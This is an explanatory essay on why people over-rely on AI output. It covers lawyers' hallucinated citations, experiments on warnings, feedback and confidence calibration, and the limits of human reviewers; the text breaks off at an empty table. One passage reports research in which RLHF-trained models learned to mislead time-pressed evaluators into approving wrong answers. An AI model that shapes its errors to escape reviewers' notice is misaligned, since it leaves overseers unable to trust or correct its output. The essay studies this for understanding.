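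A better test is to try the system on the kind of task the user needs, with questions the user can already answer. If a good translator makes a serious error in 2% of passages and a poor one in 20%, the good one has about a 67% chance of translating 20 passages without one, and the poor one about a 1% chance. A user could therefore judge the reliability of the next translation far better from 20 passages without a serious error than from the calendar error.

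## Why do people keep relying on AI they know makes mistakes?

Many people who notice errors in chatbot answers keep using them, and the number of users is still growing. That can be sensible, since a tool that makes mistakes can still save time. But some people accept AI output unchecked even when a mistake could get them fined or lose them a court case.

Lawyers are the best-documented example. They have a duty to check what they file, courts publish their mistakes, and since 2023 the press has reported on citations invented by AI. An invented citation looks like any other until somebody looks it up, so the error isn't obvious, but checking takes only a minute or so. If people learn to check from publicity about AI errors, lawyers should have learned by now.

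### Invented cases in court

In 2023 two lawyers in New York filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The judge penalised them and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Appeals courts now quote that line to other lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The software developer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would "inoculate" lawyers and other professionals against the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* Willison (2025) called this naive.

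Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions that deal with material hallucinated by AI. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted the American entries involving lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October 12.

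The number of cases has recently begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, the fall isn't evidence that lawyers have learned to check.

The database can't show how most lawyers behave, because a lawyer who finds a fake citation and deletes it never appears there. The count also depends on how many people use AI. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates that there has been about one documented hallucination for every 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023. The true rate is almost certainly higher, since some fakes go unnoticed. Still, publicity may have taught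 most lawyers to check, and the database may record a careless minority.

Some of that minority had their own mistakes to learn from, as well as the publicity. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that he had cited a made-up precedent and promised not to do it again. He then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence", according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

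In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026), the chief judge of a federal appeals court, wrote that ignorance of the risk of AI errors is no longer an excuse, if it ever was. The court fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Elrod also observed that AI errors in filings are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. Another appeals court has ruled that checking whether a citation is real isn't enough, and that a competent attorney "must also read and reason", according to the law firm Steptoe.

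### What warnings change

Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then asked them to use it for related tasks. Students who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check its work on that task. The warning about mathematics made no significant difference, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some said they lacked time. "Our findings suggest that awareness alone isn’t enough," Chi Vu, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. But if most of the mathematical answers were right, the students who ignored the warning may have lost little.

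*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments from the University of Deusto in Spain in which people could see the AI's errors for themselves. Participants saw pictures of samples containing dark and light cells and classified each sample as positive or negative, depending on which colour was more common. A simulated AI put a label above each picture. It was right about 50 of the 60 samples and wrong about the other ten, which all had a 60:40 split between colours. The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten samples.

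| Experiment | Warned about AI errors | Not warned | Worked without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 13% | 29% | – |
| 2 (198 people) | 17% | 30% | – |
| 3 (243 people) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, the warning was that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Another group read that 80% were correct and misclassified 20% of the samples, which was not clearly different from either of the other groups. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. This warning reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third, the difference between people with and without it could be due to chance.

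People who worked without the AI got 96% of these samples right, so anyone who had learned the rule could usually see that the AI's label was wrong. Although these errors were close to obvious, people followed the AI on about a third of them. The AI helped with some other samples, but not enough to make up for this. Across all 60 samples, people with the AI made about twice as many mistakes as people without it (roughly 6% versus 3%).

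People can know how often an AI fails without knowing which of its answers to reject. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants who used the AI said they had detected errors, and they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, participants who had received no warning estimated the error rate most accurately but followed the most wrong advice.

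Warnings did not appear to make people reject good advice. In the first experiment, all the groups did about equally well on samples that the AI had labelled correctly. But most of those samples were so easy that people rarely got them wrong, so the experiment could have missed a modest increase in undue suspicion.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a less effective intervention. They gave some high school students a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails, then had all the students solve math puzzles with recommendations that were wrong half the time. The students adopted 52% of the wrong recommendations, and the text didn't reduce that share.

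*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. An inoculation message lowered participants' trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article on their reasoning. Evidently, people can become more suspicious of AI and still be influenced by a particular text it wrote. A short disclaimer, like those on many chatbots, had no effect.

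### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who doubt what an AI tells them and can't check it can still decline to answer a question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people do this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely describe online so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. Only some participants could consult the AI, but all of them could decline to answer.

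In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The AI had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers, all of them wrong. In the repeat, people without the AI declined 44% of the questions and people with it declined 3%.

The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by answering "I don't know". The table gives the results of the first experiment to remind people of these payments before every question. The last two columns are calculated from the other results.

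| Group | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong | Average result over six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% | – |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% | loss of 3 cents |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% | – |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% | loss of 36 cents |

When money was at stake, people with access to the AI consulted it less often, on average 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3. They gave more correct answers and declined a few more questions, but they still lost far more money than people without the AI. The results were similar in the last experiment, which displayed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines do with their summaries. Small sums reduced reliance on the AI but came nowhere near ending it. The experiments can't show what a large fine or a damaged reputation would do.

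On its own, the fall from 44% to 3% is weak evidence of overreliance. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants may not have known that. Anyone who believed the AI was right more than half the time could expect to gain by answering, and newer models often got most of these questions right when the researchers tried them.

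The share of correct answers is stronger evidence. Without payment, people who had no AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly across the experiments that recorded this, compared with 9.2% for people who had it. Some people must have given up answers they knew, or could have worked out, for the AI's wrong ones. People with the AI were also much more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average without payment was 76 out of 100 for people with the AI and 30 for people without the AI.

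### Time, fluent text and automation bias

Checking takes time, which probably explains much of the unchecked work in offices. Some of the Boston students gave this reason, and a lawyer who reads every cited case may need hours. But lack of time can't explain the results from Deusto or the film experiments. The Deusto participants only had to look at the picture beneath the label, and in the film experiments, answering "I don't know" was quicker than asking the AI.

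Fluent writing may also make an answer seem competent. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people treat contradictions within a chatbot's answer as a sign that it is unreliable, but most wrong answers contain no such contradiction to warn them. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to reply, though they didn't vary the fluency of the advice. Fluency can't be essential, because the simulated AI at Deusto answered only "positive" or "negative" and people still followed it when it contradicted what they could see. But fluency probably makes a false quotation in a legal brief harder to notice.

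The Deusto results fit automation bias, the habit of following a machine's suggestion instead of checking it. People can do this even when they can easily see evidence that the suggestion is wrong. The bias can grow with experience, because people check a machine's work less closely as they come to trust it. Scientific American describes an experiment in which participants judged whether people in drone images were civilians or enemy fighters, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Most of the participants' first judgments were correct, but they reversed most of the judgments that the robot disputed.

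The term "automation bias" names this behaviour without explaining it. People might trust the AI more than their own judgment, prefer not to be responsible for the decision, or stop checking its answers. The payment results suggest that motivation plays some part, since people offered money for correct answers overrode the AI more often. According to research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, holding people accountable for accuracy has a similar effect with older kinds of automation.

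### The fault lies somewhere else

A person can believe that AI makes mistakes without believing that the answer on the screen is one of them. The University of Milan-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes research in which people had trouble applying what they knew about an adviser's general quality to decisions about individual pieces of advice. They gave good advisers too little weight because they kept deciding that the adviser was wrong in the case at hand. Someone who knows that an AI is often wrong could make the opposite mistake and keep deciding that the current answer is fine.

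People can also assume that the errors are limited to other tasks, as the Boston students who trusted ChatGPT's mathematics did, or to other products. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* gives an example of the second assumption, from a lawyer for the insurer State Farm. After invented authorities turned up across eight court filings, she said she had believed, wrongly, that her firm's legal AI platform was connected to Westlaw, a legal database, and checked its own citations. Even products that search legal databases hallucinate on 17% to 33% of queries, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

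This belief isn't always a mistake, because someone who switches to a better AI tool has reason to trust it a little more. It is a mistake when people assume a tool is better because it costs more or carries a legal publisher's name. Of the explanations so far, this one best fits lawyers who know about *Mata v. Avianca* and still file fake citations, because they can read the case as a warning about ChatGPT and not about the tool they use.

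Readers can also take news about a lawyer misled by AI as a story about a careless lawyer. Each report names someone who did something that seems foolish, and readers may conclude that they would never do the same. That is plausible, but no experiment seems to have tested whether people blame the user for AI errors, or whether those who do are less likely to check the AI's output.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

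Finally, most answers are right, so people who rely on them usually come to no harm. Charlotin himself doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem in the courts, given how few cases he has found. Whether it is reasonable to skip a check depends on the chance that the answer is wrong (p), the chance that the check would reveal the error (q), the loss from acting on a wrong answer (L) and the cost of the check (C). Checking is worthwhile when

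p × q × L > C

The table applies this to four invented examples. It gives both the time spent checking and the loss from an error in minutes, and assumes that a check always reveals the error. The loss in the legal examples is based on Vaquill's count. Among decisions that recorded a sum American lawyers had to pay, the median was $3,000, which is ten hours' work at an assumed $300 an hour.

| What the AI's answer concerns | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Cost of checking | Average loss a check prevents |
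|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date of a film, to settle a friendly argument | 5% | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Entry rules for a holiday abroad | 2% | 600 | 10 | 12 |
| Whether a cited case exists | 1% | 600 | 1 | 6 |
| Whether the case supports the argument | 5% | 600 | 20 | 30 |

It makes sense to check everything except the film's date. If that date turns out to be wrong, the person who didn't check it was unlucky but wasn't overrelying on the AI, because skipping a check is overreliance only if the check was worth the effort. The traveller and the lawyer who skip their checks are overrelying whenever the answer is wrong, even though the AI is usually right.

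The comparison goes wrong if people misjudge the chance of error. In the earlier example of an AI system that makes few obvious errors, users who judged it by the mistakes they noticed would estimate its error rate at 0.2% when it was really 2%. They would expect checking the entry rules to prevent an average loss of only 1.2 minutes, so given their estimate, it would be sensible not to spend ten minutes on it.

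The lawyer spends the time checking citations, but a fake one can also harm the client and wastes the time of the court and the other side. If courts noticed only one fake in ten, looking up a citation would take the lawyer a full minute and save 0.6 minutes on average. Skipping the check would then save the lawyer time but still be overreliance, given the risk to the client. A tenfold fall in the AI's error rate would have the same effect. For people without a lawyer, the alternative to an AI-written brief may be a worse brief or none, but they too gain from looking up the citations.

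Some easy checks reveal little. Technion's *Who says that's true?* describes how people verify a chatbot's answers. Many checked only whether the chatbot had accurately represented the sources it showed them, or accepted an answer because they recognized the name of the website. Almost nobody asked for evidence or asked why the chatbot had selected those sources. People who check this way may feel they have been careful, but they won't find out if the chatbot left out a better source.

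Easier checks could change the comparison. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers free software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson discuss using automatic verification to help courts. If a check takes almost no time or money, it is worth running even when fakes are very rare. But software that only confirms that a case exists will not reveal that a quotation from it is false or that the case doesn't support the argument. Finding those errors still requires the 20-minute check, and a lawyer who has just seen every citation pass may be less inclined to do it.

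## Can experience teach people when an AI is right?

Each time lawyers check a citation, they find out whether the AI got it right. After enough checks, they might learn which kinds of citation tend to be wrong and spend the 20 minutes on those. To learn this way, people have to find out whether an answer was right, find out soon, see enough answers, and practise on tasks like the ones they will face later.

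Everyday use of AI rarely meets all four conditions. A programmer sees within seconds when AI-written code crashes, but code that runs can still give wrong results. Someone who follows an AI's advice on diet or investments may wait years for the outcome. Jones, Wong and colleagues point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) that a person whose AI-written job application fails can't tell whether the letter was at fault. People notice an obvious error at once, but it doesn't show them whether the answers that looked right were correct.

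### Fifty answers with instant feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how well people learn to tell when an AI is right under good conditions. Each of their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI judged to have the most dots and how confident it was, from 0% to 100%. Participants judged whether the AI was right, got immediate feedback and earned one cent for each correct judgment. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence scores and the feedback could help them.

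The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores meant different things. In the standard group, the AI was usually right when its score was above 50%. That threshold was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. In the last group, the researchers reversed the scores, so *low* confidence meant the AI was probably right.

| Confidence signal | Correct judgments, answers 1–10 | Correct judgments, answers 41–50 |
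|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

A person who used the scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, and participants in three of the groups came fairly close in a session of about nine minutes. They also became more discerning, not just more suspicious. In the standard group, the share of the AI's right answers that participants accepted rose from 72% to 90%, while the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 48% to 18%. Based on these averages, d' rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, and c hardly changed.

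The reversed signal was much harder to learn. People began below chance because they believed the confident answers. Over the last 20 answers, 44% of them were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Most people who failed to learn the reversed rule seem to have ended up ignoring the score instead of reading it backwards.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula:

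log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[r / (1 − r)]

Here r is the confidence the AI reports, v is the person's own estimate that the AI is right, b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is the weight they give to its confidence. Both b and w change after each answer, and change more when the result is more surprising. With the average values for the overconfident group, a person who sees a score of 60% would initially give the AI about a 70% chance of being right. By the end, they would give it about 32%. The true figure was about 1%, so people had learned to discount the score, but not enough.

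The experiment made learning unusually easy, because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly and the AI made about 25 errors in 50 answers. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time would make that many errors in about 1,250 answers. The experiment can't show whether the lesson would last beyond one session.

### Why people miss an AI's overconfidence

Confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, answers with a score of 70% are right 70% of the time. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that people have difficulty noticing when scores are not calibrated. In their first experiment, 126 people looked at photographs and decided whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and could then change their minds. The AI was right 70%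 of the time, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

After ten photographs without feedback, only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Random guessing among the three possible descriptions would have produced 33%.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers described the AI's calibration at the start and gave feedback after each of the ten photographs. This time 74% and 76% described the miscalibrated AIs correctly. But participants had already read the right description, so the result mostly shows that they remembered and believed it.

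Ten photographs were also too few to reveal the problem through feedback alone. An AI that was right 80% of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of getting seven or fewer out of ten right. In the dots experiment, people saw 50 answers, and the overconfident AI's average score was nearly 20 points above its accuracy, compared with 10 points in the photograph experiment. They also had the simpler task of predicting whether the AI was right. People may learn to discount a score without being able to describe what is wrong with it.

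Jones and colleagues tested feedback more directly. In one experiment, American students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an AI based on GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. Only some students were told the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued against a correct answer that the student had given and was very sure of (95% on average). The table shows how many students then switched to the wrong answer.

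| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students who received no feedback were about as willing to follow an AI that had always been wrong as one that had always been right (38% versus 48%, a difference that could be due to chance). In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong AI as wrong more often than the always-right one, but followed it just as much. So people can suspect that an AI is unreliable and still rely on it.

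Feedback protected students from the bad AI but made them more vulnerable to a sudden failure by the good one. Students had reason to trust a fifth answer after four right ones, but a good record doesn't show which answer will be wrong. The AI in this experiment was also trying to persuade people, so most of its errors came with plausible arguments, which made them harder to reject than plainly absurd answers would have been.

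### From one task to the next

People may also apply what they learn to the wrong task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju asked 240 American adults to use a simulated AI for grammar correction, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten items of each kind, and the order of the tasks varied from person to person. After each item, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

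Beliefs about the AI's accuracy carried over between tasks. If a person's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was typically 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the picture questions expecting the AI to be right 90% of the time would therefore begin travel planning with an estimate 15 to 20 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task expecting 40%, although the AI is equally good at travel planning for both.

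Some of this may reflect personality, because people who generally trust automation gave higher estimates from the start. But when the analysis left out people's own earlier estimates, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted their next starting estimate, which suggests that experience with the AI carried over too.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational. That seems too strict. A system that is bad at one language task may well be bad at another, and participants couldn't know that the researchers had set the accuracy of each task separately. Still, participants carried over a general impression of the AI rather than learning where it fails.

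Within each task, people changed their estimates more slowly than the evidence justified. The researchers compared them with a standard formula:

new estimate = (S × p + number right) / (S + number right + number wrong)

Here p is the starting estimate and S is its weight, measured in earlier answers. A person who expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, should lower the estimate to about 64% after one error. On average, participants moved only about half as far as the formula required, which in this example would leave them at about 67%.

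That average combines two kinds of response. The same researchers reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and found that 67% of the estimates didn't change at all after feedback. The rest moved about 95% as far as the formula required, but this figure overstates learning because it leaves out the estimates that didn't move. An unchanged estimate may mean that the person learned nothing, or that they changed their mind too little to bother moving the slider.

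People who never changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by about 30 points at both the start and the end of a task. Those who changed at least one estimate reduced their average error from about 31 points to 21. People were more likely to change an estimate after a more surprising result, so an obvious error by a trusted AI may be one thing that makes them reconsider.

### What ten answers can show

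Even someone who responds perfectly to feedback can't learn much from a few answers. If a user sees one error in ten answers from an AI, the observed error rate is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result) runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

The limits come from asking how surprising the result would be. If the true error rate p were 0.3%, there would be only about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one error in ten answers. If it were 45%, there would be only about a 2.5% chance of seeing one error or none. The exact limits solve these two equations:

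lower limit: 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025

upper limit: (1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025

So the AI could be excellent, or it could be wrong almost half the time. More answers narrow the range, but slowly.

| Answers | Errors seen | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 3% to 22% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 5% to 18% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 8% to 12% |

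By the time a user has 1,000 answers, the company may have replaced the model.

The interval also covers only the errors that the user can see. If half of the AI's errors look right, its full error rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 89%. If the ten answers cover several kinds of task, the user knows even less about the error rate for each kind. For example, if two of the answers were about dates and one of those was wrong, the interval for date questions would run from about 1% to 99%.

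People should count an AI's earlier answers when judging how reliable it is. If 19 of its first 20 answers were right and nine of the next ten are too, its accuracy has fallen only from 95% to about 93%. The latest error should therefore change the user's opinion very little, unless it reveals a problem that also affects other answers, such as an out-of-date source.

### Helping people learn from AI errors

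The best evidence is for immediate feedback. When the AI had been wrong four times, feedback reduced the share of students who followed its next wrong answer from 48% to 21%. An AI product usually can't provide such feedback on a real question, because if it had the right answer, it could give that instead. But it could include practice questions with known answers, or report the result when someone checks an answer later. Biswas and colleagues suggest showing how many answers the user has verified and how many of those were right, though they haven't tested this.

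Feedback that only lowers trust may not improve decisions. When Li and colleagues gave people feedback and told them their AI was overconfident, they accepted wrong advice less often (32%, down from 41%) but rejected correct advice more often (80%, up from 73%). As a result, the AI improved their accuracy by 8.0 points, about as much as it had without the feedback and warning (7.2 points).

People improved more when the AI's confidence scores were calibrated, meaning that they matched how often it was right. In the first photograph experiment, the AI with calibrated scores improved people's accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. All three AIs were equally accurate, so the difference came from the scores.

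Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a larger difference. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that expressed high, medium or low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles where the AI's confidence matched whether it was right, and by 2 points where it didn't. But the study counted an AI answer as calibrated only if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Even a well-calibrated AI is wrong 10% of the time when it is 90% confident, so real confidence scores would probably help less. The puzzles also differed between the two conditions, which could explain part of the gap.

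Examples of typical failures can help if they match the user's task. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people where an older model, GPT-3.5, tended to succeed and fail on multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, 18 of them predicted its failures better. The evidence is limited because the study had no control group and people saw the same questions before and after the lesson. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues found that such lessons didn't improve people's accuracy when they answered questions with a language model's help. Both results can be true, since a person may know that the AI is probably wrong without knowing the right answer.

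Some people also applied the lessons to the wrong questions. Their accuracy in predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios. Better models may also have fewer weak areas to teach people about. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five weak areas, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, with 11% of its errors, so a user who learned to avoid it would still face most of the model's errors.

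Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer gives them something to compare it with. Suppose a user identifies 65% of the city photographs correctly, the AI identifies 70%, and their errors are unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong cities. The AI is then right about 90% of the time when the two agree but only about half the time when they disagree, so the user knows which answers to check. Agreement is weaker evidence if both tend to get the same photographs wrong.

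The direct evidence for answering before seeing the AI's response is weaker. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found that people who accepted few wrong recommendations tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently after checking the AI's response. These people may simply have been more careful, so the finding doesn't prove that answering first would help everyone else. In the experiments with photographs, logic puzzles and persuasive conversations, everyone answered first, and many still switched to the AI's wrong answers. Because no group saw the AI's answer first, these experiments can't show how much worse people would have done that way. A person who asks about an unfamiliar subject may also have no first answer worth comparing with the AI's.

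## How far can people serve as a check on AI outputs?

Many companies and governments have a person review AI output to catch errors. The reviewer stops an error only if they notice it, know enough to judge it, have time to look into it and have the power to act on it. Some errors get through at each step. A reviewer who succeeds at each step 80% of the time, given that they succeeded at the earlier ones, stops only about 41% of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

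Anyone can notice and judge obvious errors, but most of the evidence on professional reviewers concerns errors that are harder to see, or so rare that reviewers stop expecting them.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge described this problem long before chatbots, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because a machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the operator can't repeat the machine's calculations fast enough to verify them, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

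Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Some plants made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators who only monitor also lose the skills they need when the machine fails, so the most reliable systems may need the most operator training. Strauch, in a later paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, described these problems as still unresolved.

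Reading AI drafts is more varied than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply. People who rely on AI probably still lose skill, since a lawyer who stops doing legal research gets less practice at recognising bad research.

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of experiments on complacency, which roughly means checking a machine too little because it seems reliable. It appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it. That makes sense if most practice consists of checking outputs that turn out to be right, because reviewers learn from each one that the check was unnecessary. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias.

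Bainbridge advised designers that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until the operator can no longer fix it. By this standard, Google's answer about 2027 was a good failure, because users could see that it was wrong and look elsewhere. A developer who removes the absurd errors and leaves the plausible ones makes a product more accurate but harder to oversee.

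### When errors are rare

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Professionals miss rare targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners.

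In a hypothetical example, someone reviewing 1,000 AI outputs catches 80% of the errors when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but only half when it is wrong 1% of the time.

| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 5 |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 5 |
| Correct outputs wrongly flagged | 45 | 6 |
| Outputs read per error caught | 12.5 | 200 |

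The better AI leaves a quarter as many errors after review, but the reviewer catches only 5 errors instead of 80. If each output takes two minutes to read, the reviewer spends 25 minutes per catch with the weaker AI and almost seven hours with the better one. That could still be worthwhile for drug doses, but hardly for film reviews. With the miss rates from the experiment, the reviewer would catch 84 errors and miss 16 with the weaker AI, and catch 7 and miss 3 with the better one.

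The row for wrongly flagged outputs assumes that the reviewer initially flags 5% of correct outputs and that their d' does not change. The second assumption has good support. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the rarity of targets had no clear effect on d'. Rarity did shift response bias by about 1.8 standard deviations, making people readier to say that nothing was there. For someone reviewing AI outputs, that means being readier to call an output correct. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts. Professionals and beginners did not differ significantly.

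Becoming more lenient can be reasonable when errors are rare. If the reviewer in the example kept the old cut-off, they would catch 8 of the 10 errors but wrongly flag about 50 correct outputs. The more lenient cut-off avoids about 43 of those false alarms but misses three more errors. That is a better result unless missing an error is more than about 14 times as bad as raising a false alarm, as it often is in medicine or aviation. But reviewers seem to drift towards leniency regardless of how harmful missed errors are in their work.

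Caruso and colleagues also found that immediate feedback made the shift larger. In the previous section, the same kind of feedback helped people learn when an AI was right, but the AI in the best example was wrong half the time. When errors are rare, people nearly always learn from the feedback that the AI made no error.

These experiments used letters, tumours and weapons, which people can spot by looking carefully, but most false statements have to be looked up. When errors are rare, reviewers might therefore skip the lookup rather than overlook something on the page. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that an AI model reviewing financial summaries checked more when it knew the error rate was higher. The test isn't direct evidence about people, but anyone short of time has the same reason to check less when errors are rare.

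### Knowing enough to judge

Expert reviewers can miss errors even when the errors are common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians in an experiment by Biro and colleagues caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

A reviewer who knows less than the AI can also make its output worse. Suppose the outputs in the table are yes-or-no decisions and the reviewer reverses every one they flag. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer corrects 80 wrong decisions and spoils 45 right ones. When it is wrong 1% of the time, they correct 5 and spoil about 6, so the AI would do slightly better alone.

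Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something.

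These experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and many AI systems have since become better than the people who might review them. If the pattern still holds, reviewers are now more likely to make results worse. But the experiments measured average performance, and a reviewer who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if they prevent one disaster. An organisation would need evidence that reviewers catch disastrous errors in particular to justify using them for this reason.

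Training a model on human approval can make its errors harder for reviewers to catch. Developers often ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind they approve, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested its effects in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Evaluators with a few minutes per answer approved more answers after the models were trained this way, although the models had not become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 points for computer programs.

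Nobody had trained the models to deceive. If evaluators penalise only the errors they notice, training can reward a model for avoiding those errors or for making them harder to notice. The models were small by current standards, and developers now also use other training signals, such as automatic tests of code. Still, the result is a reason not to use the same group's approval both to train a model and to show that it is accurate.

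### Time to look

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to double their output with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. It counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The average developer went from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

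Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company filled the gap mostly with automated review.

| Share of proposed changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
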